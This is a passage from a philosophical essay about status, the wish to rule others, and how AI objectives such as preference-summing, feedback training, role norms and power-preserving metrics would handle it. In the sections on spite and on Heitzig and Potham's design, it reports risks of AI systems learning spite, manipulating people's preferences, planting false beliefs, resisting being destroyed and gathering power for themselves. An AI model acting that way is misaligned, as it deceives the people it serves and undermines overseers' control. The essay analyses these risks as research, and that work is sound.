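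Competition for standing could therefore give people in Bostrom's utopia something to do, which they otherwise lack, though its effect on those who lose is less clear. Bostrom says little in his book about who would hold power. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) notes that he concentrates on technological rather than political forces, and Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom’s Deep Utopia* says he assumes total peace and complete control of AI. Those assumptions imply that the struggle over who gives orders has already ended.

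Schwitzgebel thinks such a peace would not last. Once an advanced AI can copy itself and its copies multiply faster than they disappear, their number grows exponentially. Even a civilization spreading at nearly the speed of light has finite resources, so the copies and everyone else would eventually compete for them. Someone who wants to turn a mountain into candy, for example, may find that ten thousand superintelligences want to use it differently. He does not predict that the competition would be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation.

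A world government with full control of AI might block Schwitzgebel's argument by forbidding unlimited copying, but somebody would then have to enforce the ban everywhere for as long as the civilization lasted. Whether or not copying was banned, power over others would still matter despite abundance.

### Many ladders of rank

One way to let more people rank at the top is to have more rankings. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dunbar's Function*, blames part of the misery of low rank on the size of modern societies. People evolved in small bands, where someone could be the best hunter or storyteller among a few dozen. Today they compare themselves with billions, and the media constantly show them people who are richer and better looking than anyone they are likely to meet.

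In a band of 50, everyone could be the best at something if there were at least 50 skills. Yudkowsky thinks these need to be natural skills, which people would take up even if the field were not overcrowded. Being the best at the board game Go means something because many people play it. Anyone could become the best at playing tennis with a football, but that would feel artificial. He thinks the modern world has many more than 50 natural specialities but far fewer than one per person. Smaller communities would therefore help more than endless new contests.

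Participants in online discussions disagree about whether this solves the problem. One gave the example of a man who allows the fewest runs of any left-handed pitcher in minor-league baseball, and called his status non-zero-sum. Another replied that many small zero-sum games still add up to a zero-sum game, since every other left-handed pitcher ranks lower. The critic allowed one exception, where a person cares more about a contest than the other contestants do.

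An example shows why the exception matters. Suppose coming first in a contest is worth 1 and coming second is worth −1, multiplied by how much the person cares. Nadia cares about chess with intensity 3 and about gardening with intensity 1. Omar's intensities are reversed. If they compete only at chess and Nadia wins, she gets 3 and he gets −1. If they also compete at gardening and he wins, each of them gets 3 − 1 = 2, and the total doubles from 2 to 4. But if both care about each contest with intensity 2, each gets 2 − 2 = 0, and the total stays at 0 when the second contest is added. The ranks are zero-sum in both cases, but people's satisfaction is zero-sum only when they care equally about the same contests.

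So the plan depends on whether people can come to care about different things. A sceptic in one of the discussions thought people have little choice in what they care about, because the drive for status is innate and responds to whatever others admire. On his view, a person who could stop caring about one ranking could stop caring about all of them. He also doubted that the best player of an online game is content with that rank. Another participant suspected that having more contests makes coming hundredth feel worse, because a person can come hundredth in more of them.

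Some evidence suggests that small contests can engage the drive for status. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* lists mastering an obscure hobby, arguing with strangers on the internet and playing the hero of a computer game as possible cases of people pursuing status in settings that evolution never prepared them for. Its author is unsure about the idea, but many people put years into such hobbies, which suggests that they get something from them.

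An AI could also try to influence which contests people care about. *New Cause Area*, a proposal to treat competition for status as a problem worth working on, calls this steering. If a contest rewards something harmful, reformers should try to make it reward something better. A society in which people gained rank by comforting the lonely would still have people at the bottom, but their efforts would have done some good. But steering on a large scale would give an AI great influence over what people want, and someone would have to decide what it should steer them toward.

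Separate ladders also help much more with prestige than with power, because being the best gardener gives Omar no authority over Nadia. The nearest equivalent for power is a community of 50 people with 50 clubs, in which each person runs one club and is an ordinary member of the other 49. That would suit people who like making decisions, but not the invented ruler, who would spend most of his week taking instructions.

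### Games with agreed rules

Games let people compete, and even dominate one another, without much harm to the losers. In Bostrom's utopia, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes it, people could still climb Everest for the challenge. Asking a machine to carry them to the summit would be cheating, just as taking a helicopter is today. Bostrom calls such goals artificial purpose. Hammerton notes that an AI could design challenges to suit each person's abilities.

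A game of conquest might suit people whose satisfaction from power grows with the square of the power they hold. Four equally skilled players would each rule the imaginary world about a quarter of the time. The game would give them some of what they hoped to get from a lottery for a real throne, and the losers would no longer be ruled once the game ended.

Astral Codex Ten doubts that sport would survive such advanced technology. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody knows exactly what a given lifter can achieve. If a computer could predict every result from the lifters' genes and training, there would be little reason to watch. If people had artificial bodies, the person with the best body would win, and contestants would argue endlessly about which bodies to allow. These problems are real for contests of strength but seem less serious for games in which players react to each other,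 because a good opponent is hard to predict even when both players are equally well equipped.

The greater difficulty is that a game may be too safe. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where the machines would not rescue anyone, so a climber who fell could die. A similar zone for power could require the loser of a contest to serve the winner for a year. Astral Codex Ten asks whether a climber who changes his mind while dying in a crevasse should have a word that summons help. If the servant has such a word, she can leave whenever the winner treats her badly, and he has to take that into account. If she doesn't, the winner has the same kind of power over her that the invented ruler has over others now, except that she once agreed to it.

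### Willing subordinates

There may be too few people who would be happy to follow. In Gomez-Martinez and Herz's six-country study, people who would pay to choose for strangers outnumbered those who would pay to avoid it by more than two to one. Even if everyone in the smaller group wanted to be a subordinate, there would be fewer than one subordinate for every two people who would pay to choose. And wanting someone else to decide a stranger's earnings is very different from wanting to be given orders oneself.

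Artificial subordinates would be plentiful. Designers could build a servant that liked obeying and would never come to resent its position. If the servant were conscious, its willingness would do little to justify the arrangement. Davus still has a claim to freedom even if he no longer minds having an owner, and a servant built to be content never had the chance to mind its position.

A defender could reply that nobody chooses their first wishes. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and for company, and we don't pity them for enjoying a meal with friends. If an artificial servant really enjoys its life and would still choose it after learning about the alternatives, it may be hard to say what the servant has lost. The main difference is that the servant's wishes exist for someone else's benefit. A designer who profits from its obedience has a motive to call it happy. A right to leave also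 gives the servant little protection if the designer has made sure it will never want to leave.

A servant without consciousness raises no such worry, but it may not interest a person who wants power. Most people own machines that obey them, and few feel like rulers when they use them. A willing subordinate can also disappoint. Someone who likes organizing people can enjoy leading volunteers, human or artificial, but a ruler who wants people to give way against their will can't get that from a willing subordinate.

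### Simulated subjects

An AI could instead give each would-be ruler a simulated country full of people with wills of their own. Astral Codex Ten imagines someone spending a century as Napoleon, with little or no memory of the real world. The soldiers who die in his battles would either be real people, killed to satisfy his wish, or have no minds at all, in which case he would not have power over anyone.

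If they are conscious, they have as strong a claim against being ruled at will as anyone else. If 1% of today's eight billion people each wanted a country of a million subjects, that would take 80 trillion subjects, or 10,000 for every person now alive. Almost everyone in existence would live under a despot, and total welfare, if it included theirs, would depend almost entirely on how their rulers treated them.

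Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI and moral philosophy, raised this problem while discussing how an AI might serve people with different values. Another researcher had suggested that an AI could at least build each person a private world, as isolated from the others as its owner liked. Dai pointed out that people might fill their worlds with copies of their enemies to punish, or with low-status people to lord it over. The researcher replied that nobody could copy an existing person without consent, but accepted that owners could create new people to rule. The researcher admitted that this might be bad but still preferred it to human extinction, which is a low standard. When asked to describe a personal utopia, the researcher wanted a leading part in events and high status wherever not everyone could have them.

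If the simulated subjects are not conscious, nobody suffers, but the ruler may feel cheated. As with Nozick's experience machine, a hedonist would say the ruler has lost nothing, while a desire theorist would disagree because the ruler's wish for real subjects is unfulfilled. The AI could hide the truth from him, but that would not fulfil the wish. Some rulers might agree to be fooled, as people agree to lose themselves in a novel, and for them this would be a good solution.

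It would also be hard to tell whether the subjects an AI had made had minds. The more convincingly a simulated person pleads for mercy, the more reason there is to wonder whether it has one. An AI could reduce the risk of creating real minds by playing all the courtiers itself, as a novelist speaks for many characters without creating real people. The ruler would then have at most one real mind deferring to him, the AI's, and the AI would be running his country.

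### Changing the wish itself

The last solution is to change people so that they no longer want to be above others. In describing his book, Bostrom says that human nature would become "entirely malleable" with fully developed technology. The ruler could take a drug that made him content to be an ordinary citizen.

Goetz's objection applies most strongly here. Removing a wish does not satisfy it, just as suppressing a hungry man's appetite does not feed him. An AI that could change wishes whenever they were inconvenient could "satisfy" everyone by making them want what they already had.

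A plain sum is also a poor guide to whether the AI should change how much people care about rank. If places are worth 2, 1 and 0, three people with an intensity of 1 get a total of 3. Raising all their intensities to 5 raises the total to 15, so the sum favors making everyone obsessed with rank. If places are worth 0, −1 and −2, the same change lowers the total from −3 to −15, so the sum favors removing the craving altogether. The choice of zero doesn't matter when the AI only decides who gets which place, but it is decisive once the AI can alter how much they care. Making people crave rank in order to raise the total would be like giving them Parfit's addictive drug.

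A person who asks for the change himself is in a different position. A smoker who takes a pill to stop craving cigarettes gets something he wants, which is to lose the craving. Many people who envy their colleagues would probably be glad to stop. They might also agree to give up the craving for rank if their rivals did the same, as two countries agree to disarm. One of Goetz's readers suggested something similar, that people might accept having their goals edited jointly as a compromise. The invented ruler would have little reason to agree, since he already has the highest rank.

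Yudkowsky agrees that the habit of comparing oneself with others is among the less pleasant parts of human nature. But he thinks people should look first at changing their surroundings, and make deep changes to the brain slowly. This caution seems right for the wish for rank, since it may drive much of what people achieve, and nobody knows what else they would lose if it were removed.

### Would better-informed people settle for less?

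Extrapolated volition could let an AI set the wish aside without deciding that it is wrong. The AI would act on what people would want under better conditions, and they might not want power then. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example. A friend asks you for orange juice from the fridge, but there is only lemonade. You bring the lemonade, because you think that is what she would have asked for if she had seen inside.

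Yudkowsky's version extends people's thinking in three directions:

- They know more facts and can better foresee results. The ruler would know what his subjects really think of him.
- They consider more arguments and judge them better. Arbital's example is someone who wants revenge on a rival family but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilization.
- They understand themselves better and have more self-control. A man may think he wants to ban green shoes out of kindness, until he sees how much bitterness he feels towards the people who wear them.

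The arguments have to be good ones, so changing someone's mind by hacking his brain or giving him a pill that alters his values does not count. On this theory, if a pill made you want to kill people, killing would still be wrong. The same reasoning counts against changing the ruler's wish with a drug and then claiming that his volition has changed.

Goetz's reader replied that the people whose volition the AI extrapolates would understand Goetz's argument as well as he does. The film star Elizabeth Taylor, for example, would see that not everyone can have high status, and that she and her rivals would have to agree on an arrangement. The reader suggested filling the low ranks with artificial people or editing goals jointly. Another suggestion was to keep the existing ranking to win the support of people who are already powerful.

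People can know that not everyone can be first and still want to be first, as runners in a race do. This knowledge gives them a reason to bargain, and how much each gets from a bargain depends on what would happen without one. A ruler with an army can hold out for much more than a farmer, however well informed they both are. If the AI's designers want a fair compromise, they have to decide what counts as a fair starting point before the bargaining begins.

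Extrapolation could still change the ruler's mind. With more self-knowledge, he might see that he clings to power because he is afraid, as the man with the green shoes learns that he is bitter. But Arbital rejects the idea that a valid moral argument must be able to persuade everyone. Its example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips and would go on making them after hearing every argument. A human ruler is much more like other people than that AI is, so extrapolation is more likely to change his mind, but it might not.

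Extrapolation might even make some conflicts worse. One participant in the discussion of Goetz's post said that many people would want to punish a dictator who had killed their families. On Arbital's account, they might drop the wish for revenge after long thought. They might also conclude that they were right to want it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described a tendency among people who worry about AI to distrust more and more agents, including other humans, with the power to reshape the universe according to the values those agents would hold on reflection. Someone who shares that distrust will not accept a ruler just because the ruler has reflected.

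### When morality is itself a contest for status

The hope that people would agree after thinking longer assumes that they want to find out what is right. Dai thinks moral philosophers and many AI alignment researchers want this, but only a small share of humanity does. In his view, most people are neither confused about morality nor keen to reason their way to different beliefs. He thinks they are better described by Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, which treats moral life as a contest in which people gain standing by displaying virtue and favouring their own group.

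Storr cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. That is weak evidence of a wish for admiration, because people often give a kidney to a relative, who knows where it came from. His stronger evidence is that moral beliefs vary greatly from place to place, yet people everywhere feel equally certain of theirs. The Malagasy of Madagascar, for example, have a taboo against sleeping facing west. This variation fits the idea that people adopt the rules their neighbours reward, though it does not prove that status is the cause. Econlib (2005) made the related point that people seeking status often deceive themselves into believing they have a higher motive.

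If Dai is right, the wish for rank is much harder to isolate than Goetz's film stars suggest. Elizabeth Taylor might admit that she liked being the centre of attention and accept a compromise about it. A man who believes that God placed his people above their neighbours thinks he is defending the truth, not seeking rank, and giving way would feel like a betrayal. An AI that excluded wishes that are openly about rank would still count his, because he would describe it as a moral belief.

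Better thinking might not help him either. Dai asks what would happen if people asked an AI to make them more moral, but partly meant that they wanted fewer doubts about their existing beliefs. People might also use AI advisers to win arguments and raise their standing. Each side would then get better at defending its position. Dai is therefore more afraid of some futures in which researchers have solved AI alignment than of one in which an AI wipes out all life.

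The researcher who had suggested private worlds questioned the contrast between philosophers and everyone else. They argued that nearly everyone's morality rests on something like a status game, and that philosophers just belong to a group that awards status for different things. This makes the problem broader, but it also suggests a remedy, since a group can apparently give status to people who change their minds for good reasons. Dai similarly proposes that researchers work out what good philosophical thinking consists of and then build AI that encourages it in people.

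The same researcher also thought that people already have fairly fixed values, including some concern for others, and that moral talk mostly affects which values they pretend to have. On this view, an AI could look past a man's speeches about his people's sacred rank and find that he mainly wants safety, respect and a good life for his children. Dai answered that where concern for others is weak, it has not stopped people from committing atrocities in the name of morality. An AI that set aside what people sincerely say about right and wrong would also need very good evidence about what they really want, and it would overrule beliefs that many of them would die for.

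## How do proposed AI objectives treat the wish for power?

Nobody knows how to compute extrapolated volition, so researchers and companies have proposed objectives that demand less foresight. An invented dispute between two cousins, Arthur and Beth, who own a farm in equal shares, helps to compare them. Arthur wants the final say over what work Beth does and where on the land she lives. He wants this authority for its own sake, since it would not make him richer, and he might use it kindly. Beth wants to run her own life and has no wish to run Arthur's. An AI manages the farm's money, machinery and gates, so whichever cousin it obeys will get their way.

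### Learning what people want and adding it up

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) argues in *Human Compatible* that developers should not give a machine a fixed objective, because they will probably get it wrong. He would have the machine try to satisfy people's preferences while remaining unsure what they are, and learn about them by observing what people choose. Its uncertainty would give it a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off. A machine that serves several people also has to combine their preferences, for example by maximizing the sum of their utilities.

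Like Ng, Russell writes a person's utility as their own well-being plus a weighted share of other people's. If *a* is Arthur's own well-being, leaving out any comparison with Beth, *b* is hers, and *c* is how much he cares about her, his utility is

*U* = *a* + *c* × *b*

Ng's weight is never below zero, but Russell's can be. If *c* is negative, Arthur enjoys Beth's misfortune even when it brings him nothing.

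As in the case of Dan and Eve, the sum favours people whom others care about, so kind people can end up with less. If Beth cares about Arthur but he does not care about her, the machine will favour him in dividing things between them. Russell answers that in this model the kinder person would not object, giving the example of a father and his newborn daughter. His answer is less reassuring when the person who benefits is a cousin who wants to be in charge.

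Russell thinks that people who enjoy another's loss usually do so out of envy or pride, and less often out of malice. Envy here means unhappiness at having less than someone else, and pride means happiness at having more. He repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

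If Arthur's envy has a weight of *e* and his pride a weight of *p*, Russell's description gives

*U* = *a* + *c* × *b* − *e* × (*b* − *a*) + *p* × (*a* − *b*)

which is the same as

*U* = (1 + *e* + *p*) × *a* + (*c* − *e* − *p*) × *b*

Suppose *c* is 0.3, and *e* and *p* are 0.2 each. Then *U* = 1.4 × *a* − 0.1 × *b*. Arthur cares about Beth, but each unit of well-being she loses raises his utility by 0.1, because comparison adds 0.4 and sympathy subtracts only 0.3. If his own well-being is 10 and hers falls from 8 to 4, his utility rises from 13.2 to 13.6.

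This result depends on Arthur always feeling both envy and pride. If he felt envy only when he was behind and pride only when he was ahead, just one weight of 0.2 would apply at a time. His caring would then outweigh it, so he would be better off when Beth was better off.

Russell agrees with Harsanyi that designers can reasonably have a machine ignore the pleasure people take in harming others. He also considers having it give little or no weight to envy and pride, but he has doubts because they may be essential to self-esteem, especially in their positive forms of self-respect and admiration for others. They are also hard to separate from caring. For example, a person with a caring weight of 0.3 and an envy weight of 0.2 has a utility of 1.2 × *a* + 0.1 × *b*, where *a* is their own well-being and *b* is the other person's. Someone with no envy and a caring weight of about 0.083 would make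 the same choices, because the ratio between the weights on *a* and *b* would be the same. A machine built to ignore envy should treat the first person as more than three times as caring as the second, but it could not tell them apart by their choices.

A machine that removed envy and pride perfectly would still not have dealt with Arthur's wish, because envy and pride are about how well off people are relative to each other, and his wish is about who decides. Arthur could make all of Beth's decisions and leave her better off than himself. Russell's model has no separate term for this wish, so a machine that used the model might misinterpret Arthur's behaviour. Under the model, Gidseg's capricious subjects would appear caring when they raised their partner's earnings, and malicious or envious when they cut them. A machine that averaged these choices might conclude that the subjects hardly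 cared what their partner got, and miss how much they liked deciding.

Designers could add a term for authority to Arthur's utility. If having authority raises his utility by 5 units and lowers Beth's by 8, a machine that maximizes the sum will refuse to give it to him. If his craving grows until authority raises his utility by 9 units, the machine will put him in charge.

An AI might also give more weight to whoever paid for it. Russell imagines a household robot that leaves its hungry owner to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so he thinks robots will need some loyalty to their owners, perhaps in proportion to what the owners paid. If Arthur alone had paid for the farm's AI, and it counted his utility double, his 5 units would become 10 and outweigh Beth's 8.

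The machine could also end the dispute by making Beth more docile. Russell recognizes that a machine has a reason to change people's preferences if the new ones are easier to satisfy. One remedy he suggests is for machines to learn what people accept as ways of changing their minds, such as travel, debate or time alone to think. Beth would presumably not accept months of subtle pressure from the farm's AI. Russell is also tempted by education that makes people more altruistic and less proud and envious, but he urges extreme caution about trying this on a global scale.

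Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, objects to treating human choice as only an attempt to satisfy preferences. Suppose a patient refuses a treatment she needs because she is afraid of the pain. An AI that tries to satisfy her preferences might conclude that she really wants the treatment, and force or manipulate her into having it. Wright, who follows Immanuel Kant, would have the AI respect her decision before helping her with her fear. On the farm, this would stop the AI from putting Arthur in charge on the grounds that Beth would be happier if he organized her life. Arthur's decisions deserve respect too, but the AI can respect his decision to seek authority without forcing Beth to obey him.

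### Learning from human feedback

Companies train many current AI systems partly on people's judgements of their answers. Raters compare two answers and pick the better one, and developers adjust the system to produce more answers like the ones they picked. How the system treats the wish for power will depend on the raters' choices, and nobody has to write down how much that wish counts.

Suppose Arthur asks a chatbot how to get Beth to accept his decisions. The person rating the chatbot's answers sees his question but doesn't hear from Beth. A rater who considers only whether an answer would help Arthur might choose the one with the most effective techniques for wearing her down. After many such judgements, the chatbot could learn to side with whoever is asking. If the developers told raters to consider people outside the conversation too, it might learn to ask Arthur what Beth thinks. What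 the chatbot learns depends less on how many people want authority over others than on who writes the questions and what raters are told to look for.

Another danger is that the AI might itself learn to want to beat or hurt others. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* examines this possibility. It calls an AI spiteful if, at least under some conditions, the AI wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. The paper focuses on spite because an AI will probably try to preserve its preferences, so a spiteful one could do harm for a long time. Spiteful AIs would also be more likely to fight each other when a settlement would leave both better off.

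Competition during training could produce spite directly. Suppose one AI has 10 points and its rival has 12, and the first can give up 1 point to destroy 4 of its rival's. If developers keep whichever AI has the higher score, the attack saves the first AI, because it then leads 9 to 8. If they judge each AI by its own score alone, the attack only lowers the first AI's score.

An AI could also learn spite from people. Human demonstrators often retaliate when it does them no good, and an AI that learns to imitate them may learn the motive as well as the behaviour. People in negotiations also tend to overestimate how much their interests conflict. If the training data contain many such negotiations, an AI might treat a dispute like Arthur and Beth's as a fight that one of them must lose, even if both would be happy to divide the land.

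The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two less obvious ways that training could make AIs spiteful or too harsh in punishing others. A reputation for spite can be useful, because others give in to an opponent who seems willing to suffer in order to hurt them, so training may favour AIs that really are spiteful. An AI may also learn to punish much more harshly than it needs to. Suppose a group of AIs cooperate because each would retaliate forever after a single betrayal. If none of them betrays another during training, none ever carries out the threat, so training doesn't discourage such harsh retaliation. One misunderstanding after the AIs are in use could then set off a lasting conflict.

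The group proposes several changes to training:

- Developers could reward AIs for benefiting others and select them by their own scores, without comparing them with rivals.
- They could replace games in which one side must lose with tasks that teach the same skills.
- They could tell human demonstrators how to behave in conflicts, and filter spiteful examples out of the data that AIs learn to imitate.
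- They could search for situations that provoke spite and penalize it there.

Deciding what to filter is hard because AIs sometimes need to punish others for cheating, and justified punishment can look like revenge. Filtering might also make an AI less capable, or lead its rivals to offer it worse deals. Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the effect on deals would be small, partly because rivals may not know how spiteful an AI is. It is not confident that developers can reduce spite in an AI whose training has otherwise gone wrong, but it thinks some of these measures take little enough effort to be worth exploring.

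These measures would do little about a wish for power without hostility. The group mentions excessive concern for honour or status as another motive that could make conflicts worse. But an AI that learned from kindly people like Arthur to enjoy deciding for others would pass a filter for cruelty. A filter that removed every example of a person giving orders would also remove examples of teachers, surgeons and football coaches. A better filter would have to account for whether the people receiving the orders accept them, which a transcript may not show.

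### Norms for a role

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the idea that an AI should aim to satisfy preferences. They argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, so an AI that knows only what someone prefers misses most of what matters. The standard theory of rational choice also doesn't specify which preferences are morally acceptable. They add that when an AI acts on the sum of everyone's preferences, people have a reason to misreport their own. Arthur, for example, would have a reason to exaggerate his craving if doing so could win him authority over Beth.

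They propose instead that each AI should meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should agree to them. If the AI is Arthur's personal assistant, it may help him write a letter proposing that he take charge. If it manages the farm, it works for two equal owners and should not enforce one owner's orders on the other. How badly Arthur wants authority doesn't matter in either role, just as a bank clerk doesn't let a customer take money from someone else's account, however much he wants it.

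This approach would also change what developers ask raters. Tan and colleagues complain that current methods fail to separate people's judgements about a particular standard from their overall preferences. For example, a rater may enjoy a flattering answer but still think a good assistant should not have given it. A rater with Arthur's tastes might likewise admit that a farm manager should not order one owner about on another's behalf.

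However, an AI that meets the standards of its role can still do harm if those standards are bad. In ancient Rome, an AI that met the accepted standards for managing a household would have tracked down runaway slaves. Tan and colleagues can reply that slaves like Davus have a stake in those standards and never agreed to them. But agreement gives less protection to people who can't easily refuse. Beth, for example, may accept rules that favour Arthur if she has no savings and nowhere else to live. Tan and colleagues also want many AIs with different standards, so that no single system has to follow the combined preferences of humanity. This limits the damage from one bad set of standards, but it could let Arthur look for an AI whose standards suit him.

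*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a later proposal by a group that includes one of the same researchers, argues that AI should help people flourish as well as keep them from harm. It draws on research that takes flourishing to include health, satisfaction with life, purpose, good character and close relationships. Arthur's authority over Beth is not on that list, and it might damage his character and his relationship with her.

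Laukkonen and colleagues recognize that an AI with its own idea of a good life could become paternalistic, so they want individuals and communities to choose its aims. They deny that this commits them to satisfying every preference, appropriate or not. They distinguish guidance that people have authorized from goals that someone else has imposed on them. Arthur could authorize an AI to help him become less domineering, but only Beth could authorize it to direct her.

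If whole communities may choose, though, the village with one servant becomes a problem again, because the villagers could decide that everyone there flourishes best when the servant accepts her lower status. Laukkonen and colleagues want many legitimate centres of oversight instead of a single authority. These would help the servant if one of them could hear her complaint and overrule the village, but not if each community had final authority over its own members.

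### Making human power the objective

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham propose an AI that would try to increase people's ability to achieve whatever they might want, and to spread that ability fairly. The AI would not try to find out what Arthur and Beth want.

For Heitzig and Potham, a goal is any state of the world, or set of states, that a person might wish for. The AI estimates the probability that the person would achieve each goal if they tried, given their limited knowledge and the likely behaviour of other people. If these probabilities are *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, the person's power in bits is

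*W* = log₂(*v*₁² + *v*₂² + …)

Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of eight goals has 3 bits. Squaring the probabilities favors choices with reliable results. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses covers four outcomes, each achievable with a probability of ½, so the squared probabilities add up to 4 × ¼ = 1 and the choice is worth 0 bits.

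The AI calculates a penalty of 2^(−*W*) for each person, which is larger for people with less power, and tries to keep the total low now and in the future. If Arthur and Beth have 1 bit each, the total is ½ + ½ = 1. If Beth loses her last choice and falls to 0 bits, her penalty alone is 1. Arthur's penalty stays above 0 however powerful he becomes, so no gain for him can make up for her loss.

Gains to other people can offset smaller losses, but the gain required depends on how many options the recipient already has. Suppose Beth has a large number of options and the AI takes one away. Giving two options to someone who had as many as Beth would make up for this, but someone who had twice as many would have to gain five.

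*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar measure from a list of principles, one of which is that adding an all-powerful person to the population should not change the total. If a hypothetical ruler with 20 bits of power gains another bit, the total penalty falls by less than 0.000001, whereas it falls by 0.25 if a subject with 1 bit gains another. The AI would hardly ever have a reason to help the ruler, although it has no rule to disregard him.

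### Is the servant safe from the villagers?

The protection for a person's last choice is weaker when many people gain from taking it away. Suppose the servant and all 100 villagers have 1 bit each. Under the 2025 formula, the AI would accept the loss of the servant's last bit if each villager gained as little as 0.015 bits. She would be safer if the villagers started with 8 bits each, because their penalties would already be so low that no further gain could make up for her loss.

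Heitzig and Potham's second paper lets designers adjust this. The penalty becomes 2^(−*ξW*), and a higher *ξ* (xi) gives people with little power more protection. If everyone starts with 1 bit, gains to *k* other people can't outweigh the loss of one person's last bit as long as *k* is no more than 2^*ξ* − 1. A *ξ* of 1 protects the servant from one other person, 7 from 127, and 20 from about a million. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such a strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that individuals have minimal rights. Unlike a right in the ordinary sense, this protection depends on how many people want to override it, unless designers set *ξ* high enough for the whole population.

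### Does the measure include power over others?

Whether Arthur's authority adds to his power by this measure depends on which goals the designers include. Suppose each cousin can live in the north or the south of the farm. The designers might include only goals about where a person lives, or goals about where both cousins live. In the first case, suppose Arthur, once in charge, is equally likely to send Beth north or south.

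| Goals the designers include | Who decides where Beth lives | Arthur's power | Beth's power | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where one lives oneself | Beth | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| Where one lives oneself | Arthur | 1 bit | −1 bit | 2.5 |
| Where both cousins live | Beth | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 |
| Where both cousins live | Arthur | 2 bits | −2 bits | 4.25 |

Authority over Beth adds nothing to Arthur's power if goals concern only a person's own home, but it adds 2 bits if they concern both homes, because he can then bring about any of the four possible arrangements for certain. Heitzig and Potham define goals broadly enough to include those about both homes, so their measure can count power over others as well as control over one's own life. In both cases the AI would refuse Arthur, because the penalty for Beth's loss is greater than any reduction in Arthur's penalty.

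This is only a toy example with two people. In their second paper, Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate people's ability to influence how much power others have, and they call for research on it. Some authority increases everyone's power. For example, a harbour master who tells ships when to enter removes a few of each captain's options but prevents collisions, so the AI might well support her.

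The measure also handles the kindly slave-owner better than one might expect, because his power reduces Davus's score even if he is too fond of Davus to use it. To estimate what Davus can achieve, the AI averages over everything that other people might want, rather than using only what they actually want. This includes the possibility that the master wants Davus to stay at home. The size of the reduction depends on the AI's model of how people behave, particularly how often it predicts that masters will follow a custom of leaving their slaves alone.

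Since the AI ignores how much Arthur wants authority, he gains nothing by exaggerating or cultivating the wish. But it also ignores Beth's wishes. If she wanted to join a strict religious order and obey its abbess for life, the AI would treat this as a large and permanent loss of options. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to ask people to confirm an irreversible command and eventually to obey it, so it might only delay her, but it would still have a reason to steer her towards a convent she could leave.

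Heitzig and Potham also describe less welcome behaviour. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more of their goals. For instance, it could tell each cousin that the other was certain to keep an agreement. It would probably let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently end its help to people. While increasing people's power, it might gain even more for itself, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand.

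Their one experiment used a small simulated grid with a robot, a person and a locked door. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that an AI can learn to be helpful without knowing someone's goal. The grid had only one person, who could not want anything at another's expense, so the experiment did not test disputes like Arthur and Beth's.

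### Limits on what an AI will help with

All of these designs give an AI a goal. AI companies also publish rules about what their models should refuse to do, and these rules can apply whatever the model's goal is.

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power in extreme and illegitimate ways. Anthropic reasons that people who seized power in the past needed help from soldiers, officials and others, who could refuse. It wants Claude's refusal to act as a similar check in case AI takes over their work. This rule would apply if the invented ruler tried to replace his generals and tax collectors with Claude.

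Anthropic allows Claude to help people who seek power legitimately, as many do in ordinary business and politics. For example, Claude could help a candidate for mayor write her speeches, but it should not help her cancel the next election. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by methods widely accepted as fair or by fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections and a free press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. These tests are close to the distinction between accountable and unaccountable power.

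OpenAI takes a similar position in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In a September 2025 version, the company commits not to let its models be used to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. It also lists persecution and mass surveillance among the harms its models should never facilitate.

Arthur's plans for one farm are far too small to count as an extreme concentration of power. If he asked Claude for help, Claude would have to rely on its general judgement about harm to Beth. Most domination happens on this scale, in families and workplaces, where rules against seizing control of a society offer little protection.

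A limit on what an AI will help with is different from a judgement about welfare. A company can forbid its AI to help a would-be dictator without deciding whether power would make him better off, or whether that benefit should count towards society's total welfare, so people who disagree about those questions can still agree on the rule.

But refusing to help Arthur does not free Beth if he already controls her, and he may find another AI that will help him. Limiting what an AI may do also does not change its objective. Suppose the farm's AI maximizes a total that includes Arthur's wish for authority, but has a rule against forcing Beth to obey. It would still have a reason to talk her into obeying him, or to run the farm so that obeying him became her best option.

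## Would people who hold power accept an objective that ignores this wish?

Suppose the invented ruler's country makes a component that every large AI system needs. If he learns that a planned AI will ignore his wish to rule, he can refuse to sell the component, or use it to build an AI that obeys only him. The planned AI's designers might then offer to count his wish.

The designers would count the ruler's wish for power to get his cooperation, whether or not his power is good for anyone. A family can pay a ransom without thinking that the kidnapper deserves the money. The moral case for counting a wish depends on what the wish is for and whose it is, while the practical case depends on how much trouble the person can cause. A prisoner who wants to command others has as good a moral case as the ruler, but nobody needs his cooperation. The designers would have just as strong a practical reason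 to grant the ruler a different wish, such as having his face carved on the Moon, if that were all he cared about.

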